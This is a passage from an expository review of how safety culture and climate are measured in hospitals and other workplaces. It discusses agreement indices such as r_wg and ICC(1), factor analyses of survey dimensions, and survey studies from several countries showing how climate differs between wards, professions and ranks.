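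### Agreement that has nothing to do with the group

The baseline of random answering also exaggerates agreement, because it assumes that people with no real opinion would tick 1 as often as 4. Many of them would probably choose an inoffensive answer. Suppose they ticked only 3, 4 or 5, each equally often. Random answering would then have a variance of 0.67 instead of 2, and team A's r_wg would fall from 0.83 to 0.50 without anyone changing an answer. Researchers can choose a more realistic baseline, but O'Neill notes that they have little incentive to, since doing so makes their groups look less united.

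In *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs*, Woehr, Loignon and colleagues (2015) tested how much agreement depends on belonging to the same group. They compared agreement values from published research with those from a large sample of student teams in several countries and from "pseudo teams" whose members they had put together at random. They concluded that generally accepted r_wg values can, in some circumstances, reflect "pseudo-agreement", where people give similar ratings without having the same team in mind. A high r_wg is therefore hard to interpret when ICCs are low.

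This is a problem for anyone who wants to show that an organisation has one safety culture, because a single culture would produce a high r_wg with a low ICC(1). The third company in the table has this pattern. Its twelve employees may share a climate, or people in any company may answer 3 or 4 to that statement.

One check is to reassign the answers to random teams and see whether the real teams agree more closely. *Central tendency and matched difference approaches for assessing interrater agreement* sets out a procedure of this kind, which its 2018 abstract describes for both r_wg and ICC(1). But the check would not help with the third company, because if everybody shares a culture, random teams from the same company will agree just as well as real ones. The researcher has to survey other companies and see whether their answers differ.

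*On the usefulness of the ICC(1) and rWG index* (2010) recommends relying mainly on ICC(1) when the two indices conflict. That is sensible for researchers deciding whether to compare teams. It would be a mistake for researchers asking whether a company has a single climate, because ICC(1) is 0 both in the second company, where teammates disagree, and in the third, where nearly everyone agrees.

### Disagreement as a finding

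Researchers who study climate strength treat disagreement as something worth measuring in its own right, not just as an obstacle to measuring climate. They use the average of a group's answers as its score for climate, and either r_wg or the standard deviation of those answers as its score for strength. Nijstad and colleagues explain that whether a deviating answer counts as error or as information depends on the researcher's theory. Members may disagree because they misjudge a situation they share, or because they are in different situations, as when a leader trusts some members of a team and keeps others at a distance.

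When strength is measured this way, a group whose average is close to 1 or 5 will look united because its ratings have no room to spread widely. O'Neill cites a correlation of 0.63 between groups' average ratings and their r_wg. Units with very good scores may therefore seem to have stronger climates than units with middling scores only because their averages are near the end of the scale. An index called a_wg corrects for this by comparing a group's variance with the largest variance possible for its average.

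The other consequence is that r_wg can be negative when a group has split into camps. If three members of the paint factory's maintenance unit answer 1 on reporting and the foreman answers 5, the variance is 4, twice that of random answering, and r_wg is −1. Researchers usually reset negative values to 0, on the theory that they come from chance, but this would make the sharply divided unit look as if its members had answered at random. A researcher who sees a negative value should look for camps before resetting it to 0.

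### Who answers, and about what

The wording of a statement changes what agreement with it means. *Dispersion composition models in multilevel research* gives the example "I make a difference in this organization", which is about the person answering, so two colleagues can answer differently and both be right. When a statement is about "we" or "this unit", colleagues are describing the same thing, so different answers suggest that somebody is mistaken or that they have seen different things. Sexton and colleagues' questionnaire uses both types to measure job satisfaction, including "I like my job" and "This ICU is a good place to work". The word "we" can also be ambiguous, because a nurse may take it to mean her shift, her ward or nurses in general.

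Missing answers could make a unit look both safer and more united than it is, because people who think it is unsafe to speak up may well be the most likely not to respond. Sexton and colleagues got back 67% of their questionnaires, which is fairly good for a survey of this type. At that rate, eight people in a unit of twelve would reply. Suppose all eight give a 4, while the other four would have given a 2 but don't trust the promise of anonymity. The results would show an average of 4 and perfect agreement. With all twelve answers, the average would be 3.3 and r_wg would be 0.52.

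Researchers must also decide who belongs to a unit. Sexton and colleagues invited everybody who influenced a clinical area's working environment or was influenced by it, from senior doctors to ward clerks, provided they had worked there for a month. Many surveys use the organisation chart, which can hide a division completely. In the second company in the table, grouping by team gives an ICC(1) of 0. But suppose that in each team the foreman answered 5, his deputy 4, an experienced worker 3 and an apprentice 2. Grouping the same twelve answers by rank gives an r_wg of 1 in every group and an ICC(1) of 1. The company would have four climates, each shared completely within one rank, that a comparison of teams could never detect. Neither grouping would detect the safety cultures Richter found in Denmark, which had followers at every level of the firm.

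### What a questionnaire leaves out

Even genuine agreement may come from shared circumstances rather than a shared culture. The people in Bliese's warm room agree that it is warm, but they were put there at random and need not share any values. Similarly, a crew may agree that tools are always missing because that is true.

Patient records can show safety problems that a staff survey misses. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* (Liston, O'Connor and Ward, 2023) combined a survey of an Irish intensive care unit with patient records and incident reports. Of the 101 staff who replied to the survey, 98% rated patient safety in the unit as good, very good or excellent. The researchers then picked ten patients' records at random from a two-week period and found 16 adverse events. Staff had entered none of these in the hospital's reporting system, though they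 had reported 11 other events that month.

Ten records are very few, and nearly all the harm in them was temporary or slight, which may be why nobody reported it. The survey's response rate was also only 47%. Its overall rating was falsely reassuring, but the survey did not miss the problem entirely, because the answers to its more specific questions were consistent with the records. Only 45% of respondents thought that staff usually reported a mistake caught before it reached the patient, and 49% thought that staff spoke up when somebody senior did something unsafe.

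In the space for comments, a nurse wrote about being "blamed for putting too many incident reports" and now avoiding them where possible. A rating could not have explained why the nurse avoided reports. An interviewer could ask who blamed the nurse and whether other nurses had drawn the same lesson, and an observer could see what happens when somebody starts to fill in a report. But interviews and observation are slow and usually cover few people.

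Some critics doubt that surveys can measure culture at all. If culture consists of assumptions that people do not notice, as Schein holds, a questionnaire cannot detect them, however closely the answers agree. Sexton and colleagues partly agree, saying that surveys generally cannot capture the behaviour, values and competencies that also belong to culture.

People's survey answers can be evidence of an assumption even when they can't report it. A crew that assumes only beginners need goggles will probably give a low rating to "Everyone here wears eye protection", but so will a crew whose goggles are all scratched. Researchers can use the survey to choose which crews to visit, and a visit may show which explanation is right.

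Agreement in survey scores is harder to investigate than disagreement because it gives the researcher no obvious place to start. In the firm that Richter and Koch describe, a man who believed that skilled workers were not in danger and a colleague who wanted every hazard removed could both have given a 5 to "I work safely". Their r_wg would have been 1, indicating perfect agreement, even though they held different views of safety.

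## Is safety culture one quality or several?

A hospital's friendliest ward could also be the one where people are most afraid to admit a mistake. If the dimensions of safety culture usually rise and fall together, such wards are rare, and one overall score describes most wards well enough. If such wards are common, it makes little sense to call one ward's safety culture better than another's without saying in what respect.

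### Four lists of dimensions

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire has six dimensions. Another widely used questionnaire, the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, had 12 when the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released it in 2004, and version 2.0, from 2019, has ten. In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed nine traits of a positive safety culture, and the nuclear industry later added a tenth, decision-making.

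Reason's 1997 list has four components. In a reporting culture, people report errors and near misses. In a just culture, they trust that nobody will punish an honest mistake but know that recklessness has consequences. In a flexible culture, when work gets hectic, decisions can pass to whoever knows most about the problem. In a learning culture, people draw the right conclusions and act on them.

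| Subject | Safety Attitudes Questionnaire | Hospital survey 2.0 | US nuclear traits (2011) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking up and reporting | Part of teamwork climate and safety climate | Communication openness; reporting of events | Environment for raising concerns | Reporting culture |
| Blame | Part of safety climate | Response to error | Part of environment for raising concerns | Just culture |
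| Learning | Part of safety climate | Organisational learning; communication about error | Continuous learning; problem identification and resolution | Learning culture |
| Leaders | Perceptions of management | Supervisor support; hospital management support | Leadership values and actions | None |
| Working together | Teamwork climate | Teamwork; handoffs and information exchange | Safety communication; respectful work environment | Flexible culture, in part |
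| Resources and organisation of work | Working conditions | Staffing and work pace | Work processes | None |
| The individual | Job satisfaction; stress recognition | None | Personal accountability; questioning attitude | None |

The lists match only roughly because they group the same topics differently. Difficulty in speaking up about a patient's care counts as teamwork in the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire and as communication openness in the hospital survey. Sexton and colleagues even put one statement, about whether there are enough staff, under working conditions in their examples and under perceptions of management in their results.

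The number of dimensions also depends on what the designers wanted to ask. Sexton and colleagues set out to cover four themes, but answers about one of them, organisational climate, kept splitting into three groups, which made six dimensions. Version 2.0 of the hospital survey, from 2019, lacks two of the original dimensions, teamwork across units and overall perceptions of safety. Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues write in *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture* that one aim of the revision was to shorten the survey.

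In *Adaptation and Psychometric Evaluation of a Patient Safety Culture Instrument*, Martins, Bucher Andary and colleagues (2026) adapted AHRQ's nursing home survey for home care in Switzerland. They added a dimension for reporting because nine of their ten experts wanted it, which brought the total to 13. *Assessing safety climate in acute hospital settings* compares five hospital questionnaires, one of which, the Safety Organizing Scale, has a single factor. The number of dimensions in a questionnaire therefore can't settle how many qualities make up safety culture.

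### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts with a table of how strongly the answers to each pair of statements correlate. A correlation of 1 means that people's answers to one statement perfectly predict their answers to the other, and 0 means they don't help predict them at all. Researchers assume that a few unseen qualities, called factors, produce these correlations. Each statement has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with its factor.

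Suppose a questionnaire has three statements about blame and three about staffing, all with loadings of 0.8. Two statements about blame should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the blame and staffing factors are uncorrelated, a statement about blame and one about staffing should correlate at 0. If the factors correlate at 0.5, those two statements should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.32. If a single factor lies behind all six statements, every pair should correlate at 0.64. Researchers see only the correlations and infer the factors from them.

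In an exploratory analysis, the researcher looks for the smallest number of factors that reproduces the correlations reasonably well. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher says beforehand which statements belong to which factor, then checks how closely the predicted correlations match the real ones. A common measure of this match is the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1. Researchers usually accept a CFI of at least 0.90 or 0.95.

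Researchers can also apply the same procedure to the factors themselves. When the factors correlate, a general factor may lie behind them, as *The safety attitudes questionnaire for out-of-hours service in primary healthcare* explains. Safety culture would then be both one quality and several. If ten dimensions all correlated at 0.5, for example, a general factor could account for half of the variation in each, and the other half would be specific to that dimension.

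### Fifty thousand hospital staff

Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, tested the survey's original 12 dimensions on answers from 50,513 staff in 2,267 units of 331 American hospitals. The hospitals volunteered their data, and their response rates ranged from 6% to 100%, averaging 55%. Nurses made up 45% of respondents, while doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners together made up only 5%.

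The statements fitted their own dimensions well, with an average loading of 0.80. But Sorra and Dyer analysed each dimension separately, so they did not test whether one general factor could explain all 42 statements. Their evidence on that point is the strength of the correlations between dimensions.

| Correlation between dimensions | Individuals | Units | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all pairs | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
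| Lowest pair: staffing and frequency of reporting | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Highest pair: teamwork across units and handoffs | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Every correlation is positive, so a hospital that scores well on one dimension tends to score well on the others. But most of the correlations are well below 1. Sorra and Dyer considered two dimensions too alike to count separately if their correlation exceeded 0.80. Only one pair did, in the comparison of hospitals. Both dimensions in that pair concern dealings between units, which probably explains the overlap.

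The correlations are probably higher for hospital averages than for individual answers because averaging removes noise. A nurse may misread a statement or answer it after a terrible shift, but such errors largely cancel out over the 150 or so respondents in an average hospital. The higher correlations therefore do not show that the aspects of safety culture are more closely linked in hospitals than in the people who work there.

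Reason argued that people will report errors only if they trust the organisation to treat them justly. Yet the correlation between ratings of how fairly a hospital responds to error and ratings of how often mistakes get reported was one of the weaker ones, at 0.23 for individuals, 0.32 for units and 0.42 for hospitals. Feedback about errors was more closely related to reporting, at 0.45 for individuals and 0.65 for hospitals. Perhaps never hearing what came of a report discourages people more than fear does. Correlations cannot establish that, but these suggest that a hospital can have a strong just culture without a strong reporting culture.

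### Small ICCs and dependable averages

For each statement, Sorra and Dyer also calculated ICC(1), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. It averaged 0.10 when they grouped people by unit (range 0.06 to 0.23) and 0.05 when they grouped them by hospital (range 0.02 to 0.10).

The averages for units and hospitals can't simply be added to give a combined 15% of the variation. They come from separate analyses of the same answers, so adding them would count some of the variation twice. If everybody at one hospital distrusts the management, all its units get low scores, which raises the ICC for units as well as the one for hospitals. To separate the two influences, researchers have to include both levels in one analysis.

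A survey can rank units fairly dependably even with an ICC(1) of 0.10, which means that 90% of the variation is between people in the same unit. Individual differences largely cancel out when enough people answer, and Sorra and Dyer's units had 22 respondents on average. The ICC(2) of a unit that size is 22 × 0.10 / (1 + 21 × 0.10), or about 0.71, which just passes the usual cut-off. A hospital with 150 respondents and an ICC(1) of 0.05 would reach about 0.89.

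### A general factor, or a good mood?

Zohar's original definition of climate, in which people's perceptions form one whole, suggests that there should be a general factor. Such a factor would produce positive correlations like those in Sorra and Dyer's data. The overlap is even greater in the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire. Teamwork climate and safety climate correlated at 0.94 among people in the same clinical area, so a person's view of one almost perfectly predicted their view of the other.

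But people who like their jobs may answer every question favourably, which would make separate qualities look like one. Sexton and colleagues' results give some support to this. Job satisfaction and teamwork climate correlated at 0.76 within clinical areas, but at only 0.33 between areas, which was not statistically significant. We would expect a drop like this if satisfaction influenced people's answers, because individual moods largely cancel out in an area's average.

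Other pairs of dimensions did not show this pattern. The correlation between job satisfaction and perceptions of management was 0.82 within areas and 0.93 between them. The six-factor model also fitted the differences between areas poorly on one of the usual measures, so none of the figures for areas is very secure.

Sexton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the dimensions correlate less strongly between areas than between individuals, the opposite of what Sorra and Dyer found. The difference in methods may explain much of this disagreement. Sexton and colleagues estimated correlations between factors, which removes noise at both levels, whereas Sorra and Dyer correlated ordinary scores, which are noisier for individuals than for groups.

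Individual moods cannot explain all the overlap between dimensions in Sorra and Dyer's data. With a reliability of 0.71, about 29% of the variation in unit averages comes from individual quirks. If only those quirks linked the dimensions, unit averages should correlate at roughly 0.29 × 0.42, or 0.12, but they correlated at 0.50. However, averaging would not remove a mood shared by a whole unit. If everyone on a ward resents the new rota, they may all give low ratings to teamwork, management and error reporting, whatever those are really like.

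To rule out shared moods, researchers need evidence other than opinions. In Sorra and Dyer's survey, the question that came closest asked how many events each person had reported in the past year. The answers were almost unrelated to the dimensions. Even the statistically significant correlations for individuals averaged 0.07. This is a weak test, because 46% of staff had reported nothing and the number of reports also depends on how much goes wrong. Still, it is a little worrying that opinions correlate well with each other but hardly at all with the one question about what people had done.

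Stress recognition is the clearest exception to a general factor. It measures whether people admit that tiredness and pressure affect their work, and within clinical areas its correlations with the other five dimensions ranged from −0.12 to −0.17. It can still belong to safety culture, even though a statement like "I am less effective at work when fatigued" is about the person answering, because a crew could share the dangerous belief that professionals don't get tired. Leaving the dimension out because it doesn't correlate with the others would also be circular, since discarding whatever doesn't fit will always produce a general factor.

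### Recent tests of the dimensions

Researchers have tested the hospital survey in many countries. Waterson, Carman and colleagues (2019) reviewed 62 studies in *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture (HSPSC)*. The number of factors varies between studies. *The psychometric properties of the 'Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture'* reports 11 for Dutch hospitals, *Validity and reliability of Turkish version* ten for Turkish hospitals, and *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the hospital survey* eight for emergency care outside hospitals.

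Version 2.0 has done better in this respect, though its dimensions are not always distinct. Bagnasco, Catania and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture 2.0*, confirmed its ten factors with 473 staff of two Italian hospitals and got a CFI of 0.994. Freitas, Silva and Eiras (2025), in *Portuguese cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the hospital survey on patient safety*, also found an adequate fit, with a CFI of 0.93, among 2,604 staff of seven hospitals. But they judged only three of the ten dimensions clearly distinct: reporting, handoffs and hospital management's support. (A version for hospital managers gave a similar result. In *Psychometric properties of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, only reporting, staffing and hospital management's support stood apart from the other nine dimensions.)

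To test whether the dimensions were distinct, Freitas and colleagues checked each dimension's correlations with the others against the average share of the variation in its statements that it explains. This is stricter than the usual test, which uses the square root of that share, a larger number. By the usual test, only organisational learning and response to error would fail to be distinct from each other in the published figures, with a correlation of 0.88.

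The wording of the questions may have caused this overlap. Sorra and colleagues explain that the designers deliberately added learning to the dimension about response to error when they revised the survey. One of its statements now reads, "When staff make errors, this unit focuses on learning rather than blaming individuals". In the American data on the original survey, the corresponding dimensions correlated at only 0.36 for individuals. The country or the method of calculation may explain some of the difference, but it would be rash to conclude that learning and the absence of blame are one quality when the designers put both into the same statement.

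At the other extreme, reporting and handoffs correlated at 0.08 in Portugal. A general factor strong enough to explain a correlation of 0.88 between one pair of dimensions explains little about a pair as weakly correlated as this.

Martins and colleagues (2026) tested directly for a general factor by fitting a model with one general factor above the dimensions to the answers of 672 home care workers. They reported an acceptable fit, but the model without a general factor also fitted acceptably. This result allows for a general factor but does not make the dimensions unnecessary, because the model with a general factor still contains all of them. A bifactor model would be a more informative test. In that model, each answer depends on both a general factor and the statement's own dimension, so researchers can see how much each contributes.

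Answers to the staffing statements are only loosely related, even though the statements are meant to measure a single dimension. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of statements go together, should be at least 0.70, but for staffing it was 0.62 in the United States, 0.63 in Portugal and 0.53 in Italy. The statement about relying on temporary staff fitted especially badly in the American and Portuguese data, perhaps because a ward can have enough people because it hires temps. Sorra and Dyer kept the dimension anyway, reasonably, because staffing matters for patients' safety. But the number of nurses on a shift is a circumstance rather than a value or habit, so it would not be surprising if staffing varied independently of the other dimensions.

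The evidence mostly favours several related qualities over a single one. Workplaces that score well on one quality tend to score well on others, though some of that pattern probably comes from the mood of the survey respondents. Reporting, staffing and stress recognition are too weakly correlated with the other qualities for a general factor to replace them.

### What an overall score hides

Many researchers still calculate an overall score, although Martins and colleagues note that AHRQ does not explicitly call for one. *Associations of perceived patient safety culture and work-related characteristics* and *Patient Safety Culture, Second Victim Experience, and Post‐Traumatic Growth Among Hospital Nurses* both add up each nurse's answers to all 42 statements. The first justifies this by citing the total score's reliability and reports an alpha of 0.92 for its own sample.

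That figure is weaker support than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of statements. If a questionnaire had two unrelated halves of 21 statements each, and the statements within each half correlated at 0.45, alpha for the whole questionnaire would still be 0.92.

An overall score shows roughly where a unit stands on whatever the dimensions have in common, which may be enough to decide which units to visit first. But if 12 dimensions all correlated at 0.50, the average among Sorra and Dyer's units, the overall score would account for only 54% of the differences between units on any one dimension. It would miss the other 46%, which is partly noise but also includes differences a manager needs to know about.

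In Bagnasco and colleagues' Italian survey, 80% of paediatric units' answers on teamwork were favourable, the highest share of any type of unit, but only 31% were favourable on response to error, the second lowest. Surgical units had 69% and 41%. Averaged over the two dimensions, the two types of unit look alike, with 56% for paediatrics and 55% for surgery. A manager who saw only the averages would have no reason to ask why paediatric staff rate their teamwork so highly but feel that their mistakes are held against them. The sample was small, and the differences in teamwork could be due to chance.

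An overall score may also cover different dimensions for different people. When Sorra and colleagues tested version 2.0 in 25 hospitals, about a third of respondents answered "Does not apply or don't know" to statements about reporting and handoffs. Most of those who gave this answer had no contact with patients. A receptionist's overall score might therefore leave out these two dimensions, while a nurse's includes them.

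Finally, an average treats the dimensions as interchangeable, so a high score for teamwork offsets a low one for reporting. Good teamwork may sometimes make up for poor reporting, as when a colleague notices a wrong dose and corrects it. But if nobody reports the confusing label that caused the mistake, another ward could make the same mistake, even if its nurses work well together.

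## How much does safety culture differ inside a hospital?

Much of the evidence on differences between units comes from hospitals, which are divided into wards and often survey their staff. The surveys measure safety climate, even when their titles refer to culture. In these surveys, wards differ clearly on some dimensions and hardly at all on others. There are also differences between professions and between ranks, which do not always follow ward boundaries.

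### Forty-five units in one Norwegian hospital

*Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2010) reports a survey of the clinical staff of Akershus University Hospital, just outside Oslo, in late 2006. The survey used a Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which has seven dimensions because it covers unit and hospital managers separately. Of 1,911 people in 45 units, 1,306 (68%) replied. The units belonged to ten departments and included 27 wards, 14 outpatient services and four laboratories, all called wards here for simplicity.

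The researchers divided the variation in each dimension into differences between departments, between wards in the same department, and between people on the same ward. They calculated all three shares in one analysis, so the shares can be added together, unlike Sorra and Dyer's separate figures for units and hospitals.

| Dimension | Between departments | Between wards | Departments and wards together | Between individuals |
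|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views of unit management | 7.4% | 13.2% | 21% | 79% |
| Teamwork climate | 5.2% | 13.8% | 19% | 81% |
| Job satisfaction | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15% | 85% |
| Safety climate | 5.2% | 9.0% | 14% | 86% |
| Working conditions | 9.3% | 5.0% | 14% | 86% |
| Views of hospital management | 3.6% | 3.3% | 7% | 93% |
| Stress recognition | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |

Where people work makes a real difference to how they rate their unit's managers and teamwork, but almost no difference to whether they admit that tiredness affects them. This is partly because the questions are about different things. Each ward has its own managers, so people on different wards are rating different individuals, as they were in Zohar's study of work groups. Everyone at Akershus has the same hospital management, and ratings of it vary much less by ward. The questions about stress recognition concern the person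 answering, not the ward.

In every dimension, most of the variation is between people on the same ward. Safety climate is scored from 0 to 100. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two colleagues on the same ward would differ by about 16 points on average, compared with about 17.5 for two people from different departments. You can therefore predict very little about somebody's opinion from where they work.

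Wards and departments account for only 14% of the variation, but the differences between wards can still matter to patients. By the same calculation, about 7% of people working on a ward whose average is one standard deviation above the hospital's would score at least 15 points below the hospital's average, compared with about 26% on a ward one standard deviation below. A patient on the lower-scoring ward would therefore meet more than three times as many nurses with a low opinion of its safety.

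Deilkås and Hofoss also tested whether their model fitted the answers worse when they left out departments. It did for safety climate, job satisfaction and working conditions, but not for the other four dimensions. They correctly concluded that they had no evidence of differences between departments on those four, but ten departments are too few to rule differences out. The department's estimated share was larger for views of unit management, one of those four, than for safety climate.

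The ward may also be too large a unit. Surgical patients wait and recover on a ward, but surgeons operate on them in a theatre. At Akershus, theatre teams were put together for each operation and had no permanent members. A survey by ward cannot measure safety culture in such teams. Deilkås and Hofoss wanted later researchers to study them, along with small groups of nurses and doctors inside wards.

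A survey of one hospital also cannot show how much hospitals differ. The table measures only the differences between parts of Akershus and leaves out whatever they share. If an admired chief executive had raised every score there by ten points, the table would be the same.

### Nineteen hospitals in the Netherlands

In *Measuring patient safety culture*, Smits, Wagner and colleagues could compare hospitals as well as units because they had answers from 1,889 staff in 87 units of 19 hospitals. They used an 11-dimension Dutch version of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture and adjusted for how long people had worked on the unit, their weekly hours and whether they were nurses. Deilkås and Hofoss made no such adjustments, so some of the differences they found between wards may be differences between professions, such as laboratory technicians and nurses.

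After these adjustments, the unit accounted for 4.3% to 31.7% of the variation, depending on the dimension, and the hospital for 0% to 6.2%. The unit's share was larger than the hospital's in all 11 dimensions. Differences between units were statistically significant in all 11, and differences between hospitals in only three.

Smits and colleagues had expected hospitals to differ in teamwork across units, staffing and support from hospital management, since these seem to be matters for the whole hospital. Of these, only teamwork across units differed significantly between hospitals (4.4%). Hospitals also differed significantly in feedback and learning from error (6.2%) and non-punitive response to error (4.5%), which the researchers had expected to depend on the unit.

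A plausible explanation is that Dutch staff at the time sent incident reports to a central committee in their hospital, which presumably reacted in much the same way whichever unit a report came from. Nurses in surgery and paediatrics would therefore have had similar experiences of reporting. If so, the common procedure had given each hospital something like a single climate for handling errors, which would fit Reason's view that organisations get their cultures from shared practices. That climate might not have lasted, because the units in the study were about to introduce their own reporting systems.

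Of all the dimensions, staffing differed most between units of the same hospital, at 31.7%, although the researchers had thought of it as a hospital matter. Units differed a lot in whether people thought there were enough staff. They differed only a little in openness of communication, or how freely people felt they could speak, which was the least local dimension at 4.3%.

The units volunteered, and the researchers did not know the response rate for 20 of them, so the exact percentages may not hold for other Dutch hospitals. Dutch nurses everywhere have similar training and work under the same laws, so the staff of each hospital can have much in common even though the differences between hospitals are small.

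NIVEL, the Dutch research institute where Smits worked, concluded from the differences between units that the questionnaire measures unit culture and not just individual attitudes. But units differed most on staffing, and people who agree that their ward is short of nurses may be reporting an actual shortage rather than expressing a shared culture.

### Doctors, nurses and managers in American hospitals

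Singer and colleagues, in *Patient Safety Climate in 92 US Hospitals* (2009), compared professions as well as places. In 2004 and 2005 they surveyed all the senior managers and doctors, and a tenth of the other staff, in a random sample of hospitals chosen to include different types. They received 18,361 replies, a response rate of 52%. They measured the percentage of answers inconsistent with a climate of safety, which they call "problematic", so lower is better. Overall, 17% of answers were problematic.

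Answers differed between hospitals and between work areas. Emergency department staff rated the safety climate worst, and people in non-clinical areas rated it better than everyone else did.

Differences between professions were less consistent. Nurses were more negative than doctors about whether their unit supported and recognised efforts to improve safety, and doctors were slightly more afraid of being shamed. On the other dimensions, the difference between doctors and nurses depended on where they worked, so a hospital could not describe "the nurses' view" of most aspects of safety without specifying where the nurses worked. Schein expected occupational cultures to recur in every organisation. These results suggest that the contrast between doctors and nurses changes from one part of a hospital to another, although Schein did not treat the two professions as separate cultures.

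Differences by rank were more consistent. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, a second paper on the same survey, compares senior managers with supervisors and front-line workers. Front-line workers gave problematic answers 4.8 percentage points more often than senior managers, or 1.4 times as often, which implies rates of about 17% and 12%. Supervisors were in between, 3.1 points above senior managers. The pattern held in seven of the eight dimensions. Some of the analyses compared people within the same hospital, so the gap is not just because hospitals with poor climates have fewer managers. The gap was wider among nurses than in other professions, and narrower among doctors.

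A study of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, found a larger gap. Hartmann, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *An Overview of Patient Safety Climate in the VA*, used the same questionnaire in 30 of these hospitals and got 4,547 replies, a response rate of 49%. The share of problematic answers averaged 17.5%, ranging from 12.0% in the best hospital to 23.7% in the worst. The share was 9.8% for senior managers and 18.3% for everyone else, according to *Veterans Administration hospitals have a generally positive safety climate*, a short summary of the study.

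The gap between senior managers and their staff was 8.5 points, nearly three quarters of the gap between the best and worst of the 30 hospitals. Because those two hospitals are the extremes, and chance will have pushed them further apart, the gap between senior managers and staff is probably larger than the gap between most pairs of hospitals. However, senior managers gave significantly fewer problematic answers on only five of the 11 scales.

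This makes it hard to learn from a hospital's leaders whether it has one safety culture. On average, leaders see the fewest problems, and there are too few of them to change the hospital's average much. A chief executive's impression may therefore be far from the hospital's average even when every ward's average is close to it.

Hartmann and colleagues also surveyed everyone in what they called high-hazard units at ten of the hospitals, chosen at random. People in these units saw a worse safety climate than people in other areas, and according to the summary, emergency departments, intensive care and operating rooms were the worst. Clinical staff also saw a worse climate than non-clinical staff. The most favourable result in the summary, that 83% of answers raised no concern, is an average over all of these groups.

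### Intensive care in Ethiopia

Recent surveys in quite different settings have also found larger differences inside hospitals than between them. Fekadu, Muir and colleagues (2025), in *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings*, used version 2.0 of the hospital survey in five public hospitals in eastern Ethiopia. They received 582 replies to 686 questionnaires (85%), and on average 47% of the answers were favourable.

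The researchers compared seven kinds of unit and found significant differences in nine of the ten dimensions. Intensive care had the worst results. On a five-point scale, it scored 0.82 points lower than medical wards on organisational learning and 0.70 lower than emergency and outpatient departments on communication about error. Most of the other significant gaps were smaller, and the researchers rated the overall effects as small to medium. They found no significant differences between the five hospitals.

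Different kinds of Ethiopian unit differed on every dimension except staffing, which was the dimension that separated Dutch units most. The Ethiopian units' workloads may still have differed. Cronbach's alpha for the staffing questions was only 0.19, which means the answers were only weakly related, so a score that combines them could easily miss a real difference. Alpha was also below the researchers' minimum of 0.60 for three other dimensions, including teamwork.

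Fekadu and colleagues put the intensive care staff of all the hospitals into one group of 128, so their results show a difference between kinds of work but not how much one intensive care unit differs from another. The lack of a difference between hospitals is also weaker evidence than it would be in a national sample, because the study covered only five hospitals, all from one region and chosen partly because they were willing to take part.

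Still, the Ethiopian results cast doubt on the idea that each kind of unit has a typical safety climate everywhere. In the American hospitals that Singer and colleagues studied, emergency staff reported the worst climate. In Ethiopia, emergency and outpatient departments together scored significantly higher than intensive care on all nine dimensions where units differed, though the outpatient clinics may have raised the average.

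### Seven labour wards in Sweden

Comparing intensive care with a medical ward doesn't separate differences between the staff from differences between their jobs. Ivert, Freyland and colleagues (2026), in *Ready for change?*, avoided most of this problem by comparing seven Swedish labour wards, which all do much the same work. They surveyed 312 midwives, 153 doctors and 180 nurse assistants, with a response rate of 75%, and left out managers.

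Eta squared (η²) measures differences between groups as the share of the variation in answers that is associated with a given factor, such as profession. It resembles ICC(1) but is calculated differently. By a common convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 moderate and 0.14 large. η² for profession was at most 0.04 in each of the ten dimensions of safety culture, while η² for ward ranged from 0.05 to 0.43.

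| Dimension | η² for profession | η² for ward | Lowest ward average | Highest ward average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing and work pace | 0.04 | 0.43 | 2.50 | 4.24 |
| Teamwork | 0.02 | 0.12 | 3.92 | 4.56 |
| Communication about error | below 0.01 | 0.12 | 3.45 | 4.40 |
| Leaders' support for safety | below 0.01 | 0.11 | 3.45 | 4.36 |
| Response to error | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3.22 | 3.74 |

As in the Netherlands, wards differed far more in their scores for staffing than in anything else, but the other differences were not trivial. The highest and lowest ward scores for communication about error were nearly a full point apart on a scale that spans only four points.

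Profession and ward also interacted in six of the ten dimensions, meaning that the difference between professions varied from ward to ward. For example, doctors might feel more rushed than midwives on one ward and less rushed on another. The interaction was strongest for staffing (0.11) and was not significant for speaking openly, reporting, handoffs or hospital management's support. Singer and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the United States two decades earlier. Where profession and ward interact, neither "the midwives' culture" nor "the ward's culture" fully describes what a midwife on a particular ward thinks.

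Ivert and colleagues suggest that shared management may help explain why wards E and F were so positive. The two wards belong to the same region, have the same management board, and had the two highest scores for teamwork. This explanation is reasonable, but wards A and B also share a region, and people on B rated their leaders' support for safety at 4.12 while people on A rated theirs at 3.58. The study also can't separate the effect of a ward from the effect of its hospital, because most of the hospitals contributed only one labour ward.

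### Is it the ward or the people on it?

If a ward's staff are mostly older, or mostly new to the country, its average score may reflect their backgrounds and have little to do with how the ward works. A study of Norwegian nursing homes, which also have wards, tested this using a version of the questionnaire that Deilkås and Hofoss had used at Akershus.

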